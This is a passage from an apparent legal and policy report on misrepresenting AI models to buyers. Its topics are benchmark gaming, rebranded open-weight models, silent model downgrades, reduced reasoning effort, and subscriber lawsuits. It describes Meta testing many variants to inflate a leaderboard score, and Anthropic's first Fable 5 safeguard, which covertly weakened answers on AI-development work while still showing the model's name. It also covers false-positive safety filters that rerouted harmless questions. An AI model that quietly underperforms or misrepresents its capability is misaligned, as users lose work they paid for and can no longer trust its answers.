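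Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version". A specialist might have understood the phrase, but many readers would have assumed they could download the model with the advertised score. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

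*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. Choosing the top-scoring version can inflate the score even if the company releases that version. If 27 equally good versions take the same test, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error in a score).

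A test of the right model version is still weak support for an advertisement if customers get different instructions, tools or reasoning effort. The surrounding software alone can change the result a great deal. GPT-5.4 scored 66.5 on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's tests, compared with 75.1 in OpenAI's report. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked five tasks that Cursor counted as failures. If the filters also apply to customers, a test that leaves them on is a better guide to what customers will get.

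Differences in test conditions can reverse a comparison. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, which is higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 58.0 on the official leaderboard but lower than the 65.4 that Anthropic reported. An advertisement claiming that Composer 2 "beats Opus 4.6" would need to state the test conditions. During training, Cursor tested Composer 2 on a fixed copy of the software its customers use, which is good practice for claims about its own product.

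The test should also resemble the advertised work. Cursor found that a typical task in two versions of SWE-bench, a popular programming test, required changing 7 to 10 lines of code, while a typical task from its own engineers required changing 181. A high score on small repairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can build large programs.

### Who can complain

The developer of an open-weight model can require credit in its licence. Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence on Hugging Face requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user quoted a similar clause for Kimi K2.5 and asked why Cursor had not followed it.

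Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. The terms of that deal are not public, but they may have replaced the requirement to display the name. Customers can't rely on an attribution clause to find out which model a product uses, because the model's developer can waive the clause in return for money or publicity. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 relies more on private deals. It requires businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement once they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year (Willison, 2026).

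A developer that sues can argue breach of contract or copyright infringement. A US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a copyright holder can enforce the attribution terms of an open-source licence under copyright law. That case concerned code written by people, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

Rivals can also sue under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law. Section 43(a) covers false statements about the origin of goods or services, and advertising that misrepresents their "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin". The company suing must show harm to its sales or reputation. Ordinary subscribers can't use this section, because the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that it protects only commercial interests.

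Anthropic could sue a reseller that sells Kimi's answers as Claude's, because the reseller is using Anthropic's brand to sell someone else's product. Reverse passing off, which means selling someone else's product as one's own, is much harder to challenge because of *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003).

Dastar copied a television series about the Second World War after its copyright expired, edited it and sold the videos as its own production. Fox said this misrepresented the videos' origin. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods for sale, not whoever created the ideas or expression in them. Otherwise, trademark law could give creators a lasting right to credit for work that copyright no longer protected.

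A company that downloads an open-weight model, trains it further and sells it under a new name looks a lot like Dastar. A company that relays questions to Claude might be in a worse position. The Court said Dastar would have been liable if it had bought the original videotapes and merely repackaged them, and a relay service arguably repackages each answer. But an answer sent over the internet is not a physical good like a videotape, so a judge could reasonably decide either way.

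The Court also left room for a false-advertising claim if a seller gives buyers the impression that a copied work is "quite different" from the original. Later decisions have distinguished claims about authorship from claims about the product. In *Baden Sports v. Molten* (2009), an appeals court held that *Dastar* blocked a suit over a basketball design advertised as "innovative", because the word referred to who had thought of the design. In *Crocs v. Effervescent* (2024), the same court allowed a claim that Crocs had falsely called its shoe foam "patented", because Crocs had allegedly used the word to suggest that the foam had superior qualities.

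A rival would therefore have trouble suing over the words "our own model" alone. It would have a stronger case against a statement such as "our own model, so your code never reaches another AI company", which describes how the product works. "American-made AI" might count as a claim about geographic origin, though a court could consider where the company trained or runs the model rather than where the original parameters came from.

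*Dastar* is less of an obstacle to suits over benchmark scores, because a score describes the product's performance. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), an appeals court held that if an advertisement says tests prove a claim, a rival can win by showing that the tests do not prove it. A competitor challenging an advertisement like Meta's could point out that the company had tested a different model, without having to prove whose model was better.

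### Does the origin matter to buyers?

Buyers' clearest reason to care is privacy. Anthropic says one Kimi user, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had entered several companies' internal code and working access credentials. If the allegation is true, Moonshot passed these to an American company. A business that had approved Kimi for confidential work could not have assessed that risk without knowing about the relay.

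The privacy argument is weaker for Composer 2. An open-weight model can run on any suitable server, so using one does not in itself send data to its developer. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) warns that Chinese AI companies could hand over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, but they could do so only if they receive the data. For privacy, customers need to know who receives each request more than who first trained the model.

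Moving a model to a different server may not remove its security problems, because they may lie in its parameters. In a letter to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, the committee chairmen cited research by the security company CrowdStrike. According to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, the research found that politically sensitive terms made some Chinese models more likely to write insecure code. This weakness would matter to programmers using Composer 2 if it survived Cursor's training. The finding is a good reason to test Composer 2 for it, but does not show that the model has it.

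A base model's name can mislead buyers about the quality of a heavily changed product. A buyer who judged Composer 2 by the CursorBench score of its base model, Kimi (36.0), would badly underestimate it, and would learn more from testing the product itself. The House Select Committee on China concedes in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that American companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower cost and flexibility.

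Price is a better reason for disclosure when the seller has changed the model little. A customer who learns that a "proprietary" model is a renamed free download can compare the subscription price with what a hosting company charges for the original. Composer 2 customers are also paying for training that the original model lacks.

The attention Composer 2 received is weak evidence of materiality. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views, but people read about many things that don't affect what they buy. The news did not deter SpaceX, which obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion the month after the disclosure, but subscribers may have reacted differently from an investor.

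The FTC would have its strongest case for materiality if a seller knew that customers had rules about suppliers and hid a model's origin from them. Government contractors that avoid Chinese technology are an example of such customers. For individual programmers, the FTC would probably need a survey asking whether knowing about Kimi would have changed their decision to choose or pay for Composer 2. A traveller asking Airbnb for a refund is less likely to care which model handles the complaint, since few people choose where to stay on that basis.

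## Undisclosed switches to a weaker model or setting

A company can describe its model accurately when a customer signs up and still answer later requests with a weaker one. It can also keep the same model but have it do less work on each answer. Companies have done both to save computing power, enforce usage limits, restrict suspicious accounts and block requests they consider dangerous, and sometimes by mistake. Some customers learned of the change from a label on the answer, while others found out only after people complained.

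### Cost and capacity

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users who selected it got a router that chose among several models of different strength and cost. OpenAI disclosed the router in its launch post and listed the models, including two "mini" versions, in the system card, a developer's report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards. But many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model and blamed the router for disappointing answers, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025).

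OpenAI said it had fixed the routing faults. It also raised usage limits and brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users. It does not appear to have published how many requests went to the smaller models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a particular bad answer came from one of them. Some of the disappointment had nothing to do with routing. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

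OpenAI has also changed how long a model thinks without renaming the setting. On January 10, 2026, it reduced thinking time for GPT-5.2's Standard and Light settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also mistakenly reduced thinking time for Extended, the setting for people who want more careful answers, and restored it on February 4. The January cut appears in the February 4 entry of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A subscriber who had picked Extended could have got less thinking than before for 25 days while the menu looked the same.

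Anthropic made a similar trade-off in Claude Code, a tool that reads, writes and runs code for programmers. On March 4, 2026, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium for two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in the company's own tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks.

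Anthropic and its users disagreed about whether it had given proper notice of the change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that a pop-up had flagged it, and a spokesperson pointed to the changelog, a running list of updates. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that many users complained Anthropic had not highlighted the change. Claude Code users could raise the effort again, but Pro subscribers using the Claude desktop app could not. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher default after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort for simple tasks.

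Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company replied that it never intentionally degrades its models, but conceded that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Lower effort saves computing power, but the change alone doesn't show whether a shortage motivated it. Anthropic's denial is accurate if "models" means the parameters, which stayed the same. However, the company had deliberately chosen a default that was slightly less capable in its own tests.

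Employers can make such switches too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits*, a workplace administrator could send automatically routed reasoning requests to the smaller Thinking mini, which used no credits. The employer, as OpenAI's customer, would know because it chose the setting, but an employee might not, and neither might a client who received the employee's work.

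### Usage limits

OpenAI describes many of its switches at usage limits in its help pages. In December 2026, it automatically switched subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, an older model at a lower thinking level, when they used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the strongest option in the older family, could still be available under a separate allowance, but subscribers had to select it by hand, and those who didn't notice the switch would have had no reason to look for it.

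OpenAI is vaguer about its limits on the ordinary thinking levels. After a user reaches one, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model", which OpenAI does not name. In mid-2026, free users could not easily predict when their access to GPT-5.5 would run out, because OpenAI let the limit vary with the market, the state of its systems and each person's usage.

OpenAI has handled usage limits more openly in Codex. In late 2025, it began offering users a smaller model when they had used 90% of a five-hour allowance. A programmer who accepts the offer knows about the change before relying on the weaker model's work.

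Usage limits do not explain every reported switch. In *GPT-5.5 Model Access Redirecting to GPT-5.3 Mini on Web*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Pro subscriber described being moved to GPT-5.3 mini without warning in July 2026. The subscriber had sent fewer than five messages in the previous five hours and fewer than 50 to Pro models in the previous month.

### Account checks

That summer, other ChatGPT subscribers reported selecting GPT-5.6 but getting GPT-5.5 mini. Several relied on more than the quality of the answers, having recorded the data that OpenAI's servers sent to their browsers. In the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one subscriber's record listed "gpt-5-6-pro" as the selected model and "gpt-5-5-mini" in a field called "resolved_model_slug", which appears to name the model that answered. Others in the thread found the same mismatch while ChatGPT still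 displayed Pro, with no notice of a limit or a reset time. A subscriber on the cheaper Plus plan also reported it in *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models*.

Some answers may also have been mislabeled. One user reported that hovering over messages from the mini model showed the text "5.6 Sol used". In early August, OpenAI had announced improvements to GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a new slider for choosing how much it thought. Anyone given the mini model instead would have missed those improvements.

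Paying more did not help two users. One upgraded from the $100 plan to the $200 plan. The other spent $500 on Pro subscriptions in a month, then found that a friend's account worked normally on the same device for five days. This suggests that the problem was with the account, not the device or the app.

A subscriber in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* described four days of silent downgrades before seeing a banner warning that someone else might be using the account. Another shared a server record from August 23 in which a request for GPT-5.6 Thinking with extended effort went to GPT-5.5 mini. That person's service returned to normal three days later, and a reply in the thread mentioned a fix that had helped some users.

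OpenAI responded to the main complaint by saying it might temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, even for paying subscribers. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, it said it had worked on the problem but that such limits would not stop completely. It would not describe its checks, and it closed the thread.

OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about whether users will be notified. In June 2026, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would notify people if its safeguards against misuse restricted their access, and it was still making that promise in December. But OpenAI says only that users may see a notice in *Troubleshooting model feature access*, which lists suspicious activity as a possible reason for a "temporary downgrade". If the subscribers' reports are accurate, OpenAI broke its promise to notify them.

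OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that GPT-5.5 mini answered these requests, or explained what the field in the server data means. The substitution is still very likely, because several people found the same mismatch and OpenAI's reply shows that it restricts which models some accounts can use. It is unclear how many people were affected, how many of them had done anything wrong, or whether downgraded requests counted towards their Pro allowance. Some of them had connected through VPNs or proxies, which hide a person's location, and OpenAI lists access from unknown locations as a reason for a downgrade.

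OpenAI has good reason to restrict stolen or shared accounts, and explaining exactly how it detects them would help people evade the checks. But it could tell users that a smaller model is answering without revealing how the checks work. Displaying "Pro" above an answer from a mini model misidentifies the model, and the restriction could work without that false label.

### Safety filters and Claude Fable 5

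Some switches are meant to protect the user. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. It said it would now send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but a person in acute distress is unlikely to ask.

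Anthropic introduced a filter with a different purpose when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, the company disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models, such as work on systems for training them or on chips for AI. It would not tell users when this happened. A user who selected Fable 5 could receive a deliberately weakened answer while the screen still showed Fable 5.

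Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. Organisations that develop AI probably send more than most, which would make the share smaller.

AI researchers and developers objected within hours. Late on June 10, Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests in its apps would go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would get a notice every time. Through the API, Anthropic would block a flagged request and return a reason, unless the developer had chosen to have another model answer it automatically. Anthropic kept the restriction on the work itself.

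News reports disagreed about what users would have received under the first version of the policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described requests going to a lesser model. But Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, described Fable itself responding with limited capabilities.

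Goldman was right. Anthropic has replaced the original passage, but Willison (2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* both quote it, including the sentence "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Anthropic confirms this in its revised *System Card* (2026), which says that the first safeguards "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that Anthropic replaced them with a system that forwards requests to a less capable model.

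According to the original passage, Anthropic could change the prompt, use a "steering vector" to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or fine-tune a small number of parameters. Early prototypes of the safeguards had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

This distinction matters under advertising law. If Anthropic had secretly substituted Opus, the name "Fable 5" on the answer would have been false. The answer came from a weakened Fable, so the name was arguably true but misleading in what it implied about the answer's quality. An outsider who tested only which model had answered might have found nothing wrong.

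The visible fallbacks are much more common than 0.03% in some kinds of work. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on the programming test Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of attempts triggered one of its safety filters, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic published the lower score under Fable's name, which gave buyers a realistic figure for the service they would get.

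### The case for switching quietly

A company can save a lot of computing power by sending easy questions to a small model, and the user gets a faster answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the GPT-5 router as a replacement for a model menu that had become a "very confusing mess". Frequent notices about which model is answering could bring back some of that confusion.

But the savings come from the switch, and a small label on the answer would not remove them. Without disclosure, a company can also misjudge what its customers want. Anthropic thought Claude Code users would accept slightly worse answers in return for speed, and learned otherwise only because users noticed the change and complained. After the first complaints, it made the effort setting easier to see, yet most users left it at medium. They may have been satisfied or ignored the notices, but either way Anthropic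 still made the saving after disclosure.

Anthropic had a stronger argument for hiding its safeguards on AI development. When a filter visibly blocks a request, a person trying to get past it can reword the request and learn where the boundary lies. A visible filter must therefore be robust, and a robust filter takes time to build. According to a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic chose an invisible filter so that it could target requests more narrowly, release the model quickly and wrongly flag very few people.

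Events that week gave this argument some support. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its filters. The newsletter Understanding AI had already encountered one when Fable's visible safeguards moved the question "What is protein?" to the weaker model. Its article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the same question soon got a normal answer. Users can report a visible mistake and Anthropic can correct it, but a researcher wrongly flagged by an invisible filter would have no way to know, and outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that such cases were rare.

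A hidden filter can also do more harm than a refusal, because a researcher who doesn't know an answer was weakened may build on it instead of switching to another tool. Critics worried that academics could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is misaligned, meaning it does not do what its user intends. Even people whose requests Anthropic never interfered with cannot rule out a hidden filter when Fable gives a poor answer.

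Anthropic already used visible fallbacks for biology and hacking, where misuse could be at least as dangerous. A visible safeguard was therefore possible, and the hidden one mainly saved time, which weakens the case for secrecy.

People also disagreed about whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all, even with notice. The company said it was worried about speeding up rivals that might not have adequate safeguards, and about foreign adversaries using Claude to improve their chips. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but called hiding it a serious mistake. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still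 use its best model for research it blocked others from doing, and that this would increase its power over everyone else.

Anthropic's disclosure in the system card was still useful because the public learned from it that the practice existed and roughly how common it would be, which a notice on a single answer would not show. Researchers and journalists used the disclosure to get the policy changed in about two days. If Anthropic had said nothing, outsiders might never have found out. Other companies could conclude from the backlash that it is safer not to disclose such practices.

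Someone who gets a weaker answer needs a notice with it, in time to try again or rely on it less. A system card cannot identify which of a person's answers are weaker. Few customers will read page 13 of a 319-page system card, so disclosure there would probably not have protected Anthropic from a claim that the product's name misled ordinary subscribers. Even a notice with the answer may not reach someone who uses Claude through another company's app, such as Cursor.

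### Engineering faults

A company cannot warn customers about a fault it has not found. In March and April 2026, two engineering mistakes made Claude Code worse, and one of them overlapped with the cut in default effort. All three changes affected people using the named models:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the tool less intelligent |
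| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | The tool became forgetful and repetitive |
| System prompt that limited answer length | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

The bug came from a change Anthropic made to save users money when they resumed a session left idle for more than an hour. The program was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it cleared it again at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up subscribers' allowances faster, because the program had to reprocess text instead of reusing a stored copy.

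The new system prompt instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no problem, but Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, about seven weeks after it began investigating the complaints. It had struggled to reproduce the faults because two unrelated changes hid the bug from its staff. Each problem also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The company reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised to test each change to the system prompt more widely, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

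The explanation did not satisfy everyone. According to Nolan, Anthropic had at first implied that users were largely to blame, and some users had already cancelled their subscriptions. The company insisted it had been open about the causes.

### Confirmed switches and impressions of decline

The Claude Code complaints were grounded in real problems, as Willison (2026) pointed out, but the models did not cause them. Users correctly noticed that the work had got worse, but any who concluded that Anthropic had swapped in a weaker model were wrong. Users' impressions can be good evidence of a change without reliably showing what caused it.

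Even a careful analysis can leave the cause uncertain. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, appears to have written a widely shared study of Claude Code's behaviour. It found that from late February into early March the tool began reading fewer files before editing them and needed more correction. The shift started before Anthropic cut the default effort on March 4, and may be partly due to a February change that let Opus 4.6 adjust how much it thinks. Cherny replied that the study's interpretation of some data was probably wrong, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning.

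Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that Claude's work had been sloppy for two weeks, even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default could not have caused that, but the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning might have.

Some published figures are weaker evidence of a decline than they seem. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, both older models. The tests are therefore little evidence that Claude had got worse. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His figure would be much stronger evidence if others could repeat the comparison on the same tasks.

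Complaints about ChatGPT deserve the most weight when they include server data. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user selected GPT-5.5 Thinking, but ChatGPT labelled every answer as coming from GPT-5.4 Thinking. The user's exported data matched the label. This is good evidence of a switch, although the label means it was not entirely silent. The user had no explanation and no way to switch back.

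Other accusations rely on a model's description of itself. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user suspected a substitution because GPT-5.5 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and Codex described itself as based on GPT-5.0. Models often get these details wrong, so the answers don't prove a swap. Another user claimed that Codex scored worse on benchmarks under a subscription than through the API, and said this confirmed a swap. A different system prompt or reasoning effort could also cause that gap.

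Companies also have to separate real faults from the complaints that any popular service receives as people's standards rise. In early March, Anthropic could not at first tell the Claude Code reports apart from normal variation in feedback. It later credited users who had sent reports from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples.

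## Subscribers' lawsuits over reduced AI service

In 2026, several subscribers who thought they had received less than they paid for filed proposed class actions against AI companies. In such suits, a few customers ask to represent everyone in the same position. No judge appears to have approved a class in any of these cases, and the allegations remain unproven.

### The "5x" and "20x" plans

In June 2026, Karl Kahn, a Claude subscriber in Washington, D.C., sued Anthropic over how it advertised two subscription plans. Anthropic sold Max 5x for $100 a month and Max 20x for $200, promising "5x or 20x more usage" than the Pro plan, which cost $17 to $20. The dispute is about how much subscribers could use Claude, not which model they were given.

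Anthropic capped use in each five-hour session and also in each week. The Max plans raised the session cap by the advertised multiple but allegedly raised the weekly cap by much less. Kahn (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, calculated the weekly multiples from emails that Anthropic sent around July 28, 2025, when it announced the weekly caps. Subscribers received figures only for their own plan, so none of them could compare plans from the email they got. Put together, the emails gave these estimates for Claude Sonnet 4:

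| Plan | Hours of use a week | Multiple of Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 6 |

Some of these figures exceed the 168 hours in a week because a programmer can run several copies of Claude Code at once.

Kahn's other estimate, that Max 20x gave six to eight times as much as Pro, is for the stronger model, Opus 4. The emails gave no Opus hours for Pro, so Kahn assumed that Pro subscribers got a fifth of what Max 5x subscribers got. That assumption favours Anthropic, because it treats the "5x" claim as true. Using the 3.5 multiple from the Sonnet figures instead would lower the estimate to about four to six times as much as Pro.

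The sales page also advertised that buyers would "Save 50%" with Max 20x compared with Max 5x. According to the emailed figures, an hour of Sonnet 4 cost about 17% more on Max 20x than on Max 5x.

Anthropic's session multiple could be accurate even if the weekly one was not. Kahn alleges that one session of maximum use on Max 20x could consume 15% of the week's allowance, so about seven such sessions would use it all. If the session cap was 20 times Pro's and the weekly cap only six times, a Pro subscriber could have about 22 full sessions a week. Max 20x subscribers would then be able to work faster, but if they used every session fully they would reach their weekly limit sooner than Pro subscribers who did the same.

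### The ruling of November 6

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the plan terms clearly referred to use per session, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). It also said it had "never promised" fixed usage rates and called the suit a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception", according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

Kahn's main complaint is about the ratio between plans, which the argument about fixed rates does not address. Anthropic could vary how much everyone gets from week to week and still give one plan 20 times as much as another.

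Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let much of the case continue. In his *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* of November 6 (US District Court for the Northern District of California), he called the advertising "plausibly misleading". Subscribers pay by the month, so they could reasonably expect the advertised multiple to apply to a month's use. One of the main sales pages had an asterisk after "more usage". But the explanation that the multiple applied to each session was "two hyperlinks away", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*.

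The ruling does not establish that Anthropic deceived anyone. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and can reject a deception claim only if the advertisement itself makes deception impossible to prove.

Tse also rejected Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act. Other AI subscribers could cite that ruling, though it does not bind other judges. But the act covers only purchases for personal, family or household use, and Tse found that Kahn had not given enough detail to show personal use, while a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, had. Many heavy users of Claude Code write software for a living, so a class limited to personal users could exclude many of the subscribers who hit the caps most often.

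Constantin reports that the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract also survived. Tse dismissed the claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law. Those statutes offer only restitution and injunctions, and federal courts often dismiss claims under them when a plaintiff could win damages instead, which may be why Tse did so here. Tse also rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. The plaintiffs may revise the claims they lost.

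A week before the ruling, Anthropic had renamed Max 5x "Max" and Max 20x "Ultra". Prices and weekly limits stayed the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) reports that Anthropic's help pages now put Max at five times Pro's weekly use and Ultra at ten times. If both accounts are right, by late October 2026 the $100 plan was already delivering its advertised multiple every week, while the $200 plan was delivering half of its own.

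### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

The promise Kahn and Smith rely on, "20x more usage", is unusually specific because it includes a number, unlike a slogan such as "our most advanced AI". It appeared on the page where people chose a plan, so everyone who bought there saw much the same words, which should make it easier to try the subscribers' claims together.

Kahn's evidence about what subscribers got is more dated. The emails described Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in July 2025, and the limits may have changed by the time Kahn bought Max 5x in January 2026 and Max 20x that April. The proposed class also goes back to April 9, 2025, more than three months before Anthropic announced the weekly caps. "20x" may have been accurate for people who bought before that announcement.

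Kahn personally may have trouble proving reliance. A plaintiff claiming misrepresentation must show that the false statement influenced the purchase. Kahn alleges that the advertised multiples and the 50% saving prompted the upgrade. But Kahn had subscribed to Pro a month before Anthropic emailed its users about weekly caps, and monitored usage on Max 5x before paying for Max 20x. Anthropic could argue that such a customer knew a weekly cap applied. Kahn could answer that a buyer can know about a cap without knowing how much higher it is on another plan. The complaint also alleges only that Kahn "may not have purchased" Max 20x with the true facts, which supports reliance less than a firmer statement would have.

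### Paying full price for a faulty service

Isabelo Pascual sued Anthropic over the weeks in spring 2026 when engineering faults made Claude Code worse. He alleges that Anthropic kept charging full price while subscribers got less than they had paid for (Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers*). The suit covers people who bought Pro or Max directly from Anthropic between March 4, the day Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and May 6.

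Pascual also objects to a deliberate change that, from March 26, made subscribers use up their five-hour allowance faster during peak hours on weekdays. Anthropic dropped that rule and raised the limits on May 6, but allegedly gave no refunds for the earlier weeks.

Pascual should easily prove that something went wrong, because Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the faults had "specific technical causes that we documented in full", and it has published the dates. Identifying a promise that Anthropic broke will be harder. A subscription to Claude Code does not obviously guarantee a particular standard of work, and an accidental bug does not make an earlier advertisement false. Anthropic's argument that it never promised fixed usage rates is stronger here than against Kahn, because Pascual complains that the amount of usage itself fell. Tse's rejection of the claim about tightening limits mid-billing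 period is also a bad sign for the complaint about peak hours, though another judge could disagree.

A proposed class action against Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, alleges that the company cut services partway through fixed subscription terms. A subscriber who has paid for a year in advance can't respond by cancelling the next month, so the loss is easier to see than with a monthly plan. The case is likely to depend on whether Perplexity promised particular features for the whole term or only access to whatever the service included at any given time.

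### Putting a price on a downgrade

Even if Kahn proves that Max 20x gave only six times as much weekly use as Pro, the parties could value the shortfall very differently. In the table, one unit is a Pro subscriber's weekly allowance, and the price of Pro is $20.

| Basis for valuing six units | Value of what the subscriber got | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised rate of $200 for 20 units | $60 | $140 |
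| Pro's rate of $20 for one unit | $120 | $80 |
| Max 5x's alleged actual rate of $100 for 3.5 units | $171 | $29 |

Calculating the loss from the advertised rate would give subscribers the full benefit of the bargain they thought they had made. Using the Max 5x rate probably understates the loss, because Kahn says that plan was overpriced too. None of the three calculations subtracts the value of the larger sessions that Max 20x did provide.

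The result also changes sharply with the weekly multiple. If Max 20x gave ten times as much weekly use as Pro, subscribers paid $200 a month for it, the same as ten Pro plans would cost. Their loss is then $100 a month at the advertised rate but nothing at Pro's rate. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to dispute the size of the weekly allowance as well as the meaning of "20x".

When a company switches subscribers to a weaker model, the price gap between two plans is a natural starting point for estimating damages. In a hypothetical example, a company sells a Basic plan with a small model for $20 a month and a Premium plan with a large model for $100. For three months, it secretly uses the small model for 40% of Premium subscribers' requests.

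The $80 gap overstates the value of the large model if Premium also has other benefits, such as higher limits. Suppose a survey of buyers finds that they would pay $30 for those benefits and $50 for the model. Each subscriber then lost 40% of $50, or $20 a month, for a total of $60 over three months. For 100,000 subscribers, the loss is $6 million. If the company's records showed that it had switched only 2% of requests, the loss would fall to $300,000.

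An average can still be unfair to individuals. Someone who pays for Premium to ask a few difficult questions a month has lost nearly all of its value if the small model answered them, while a subscriber may have lost almost nothing if the small model handled only simple requests. The company could argue that losses vary too much among subscribers for one class action. Subscribers would reply that they all overpaid when they bought Premium, since none of them knew about the switching then.

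### Clauses that protect the company

Anthropic's sales page said "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion." A clause like this can defeat a complaint that a company changed the service after someone subscribed, particularly if the customer pays monthly and can leave. It is much weaker against a claim that the service was never as advertised. If Anthropic already had a lower weekly multiple in place when Kahn bought Max 20x, it was not using its right to change the plan.

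California law also requires a company with discretion under a contract to use that discretion in good faith. A judge might therefore refuse to let a company sell a year of access to one model and replace it with a much weaker one the next day. A company whose terms said "we may substitute another model at any time" would have a better defence against a contract claim than one that only reserved the right to change its plans, but it could still face a claim for misleading advertising.

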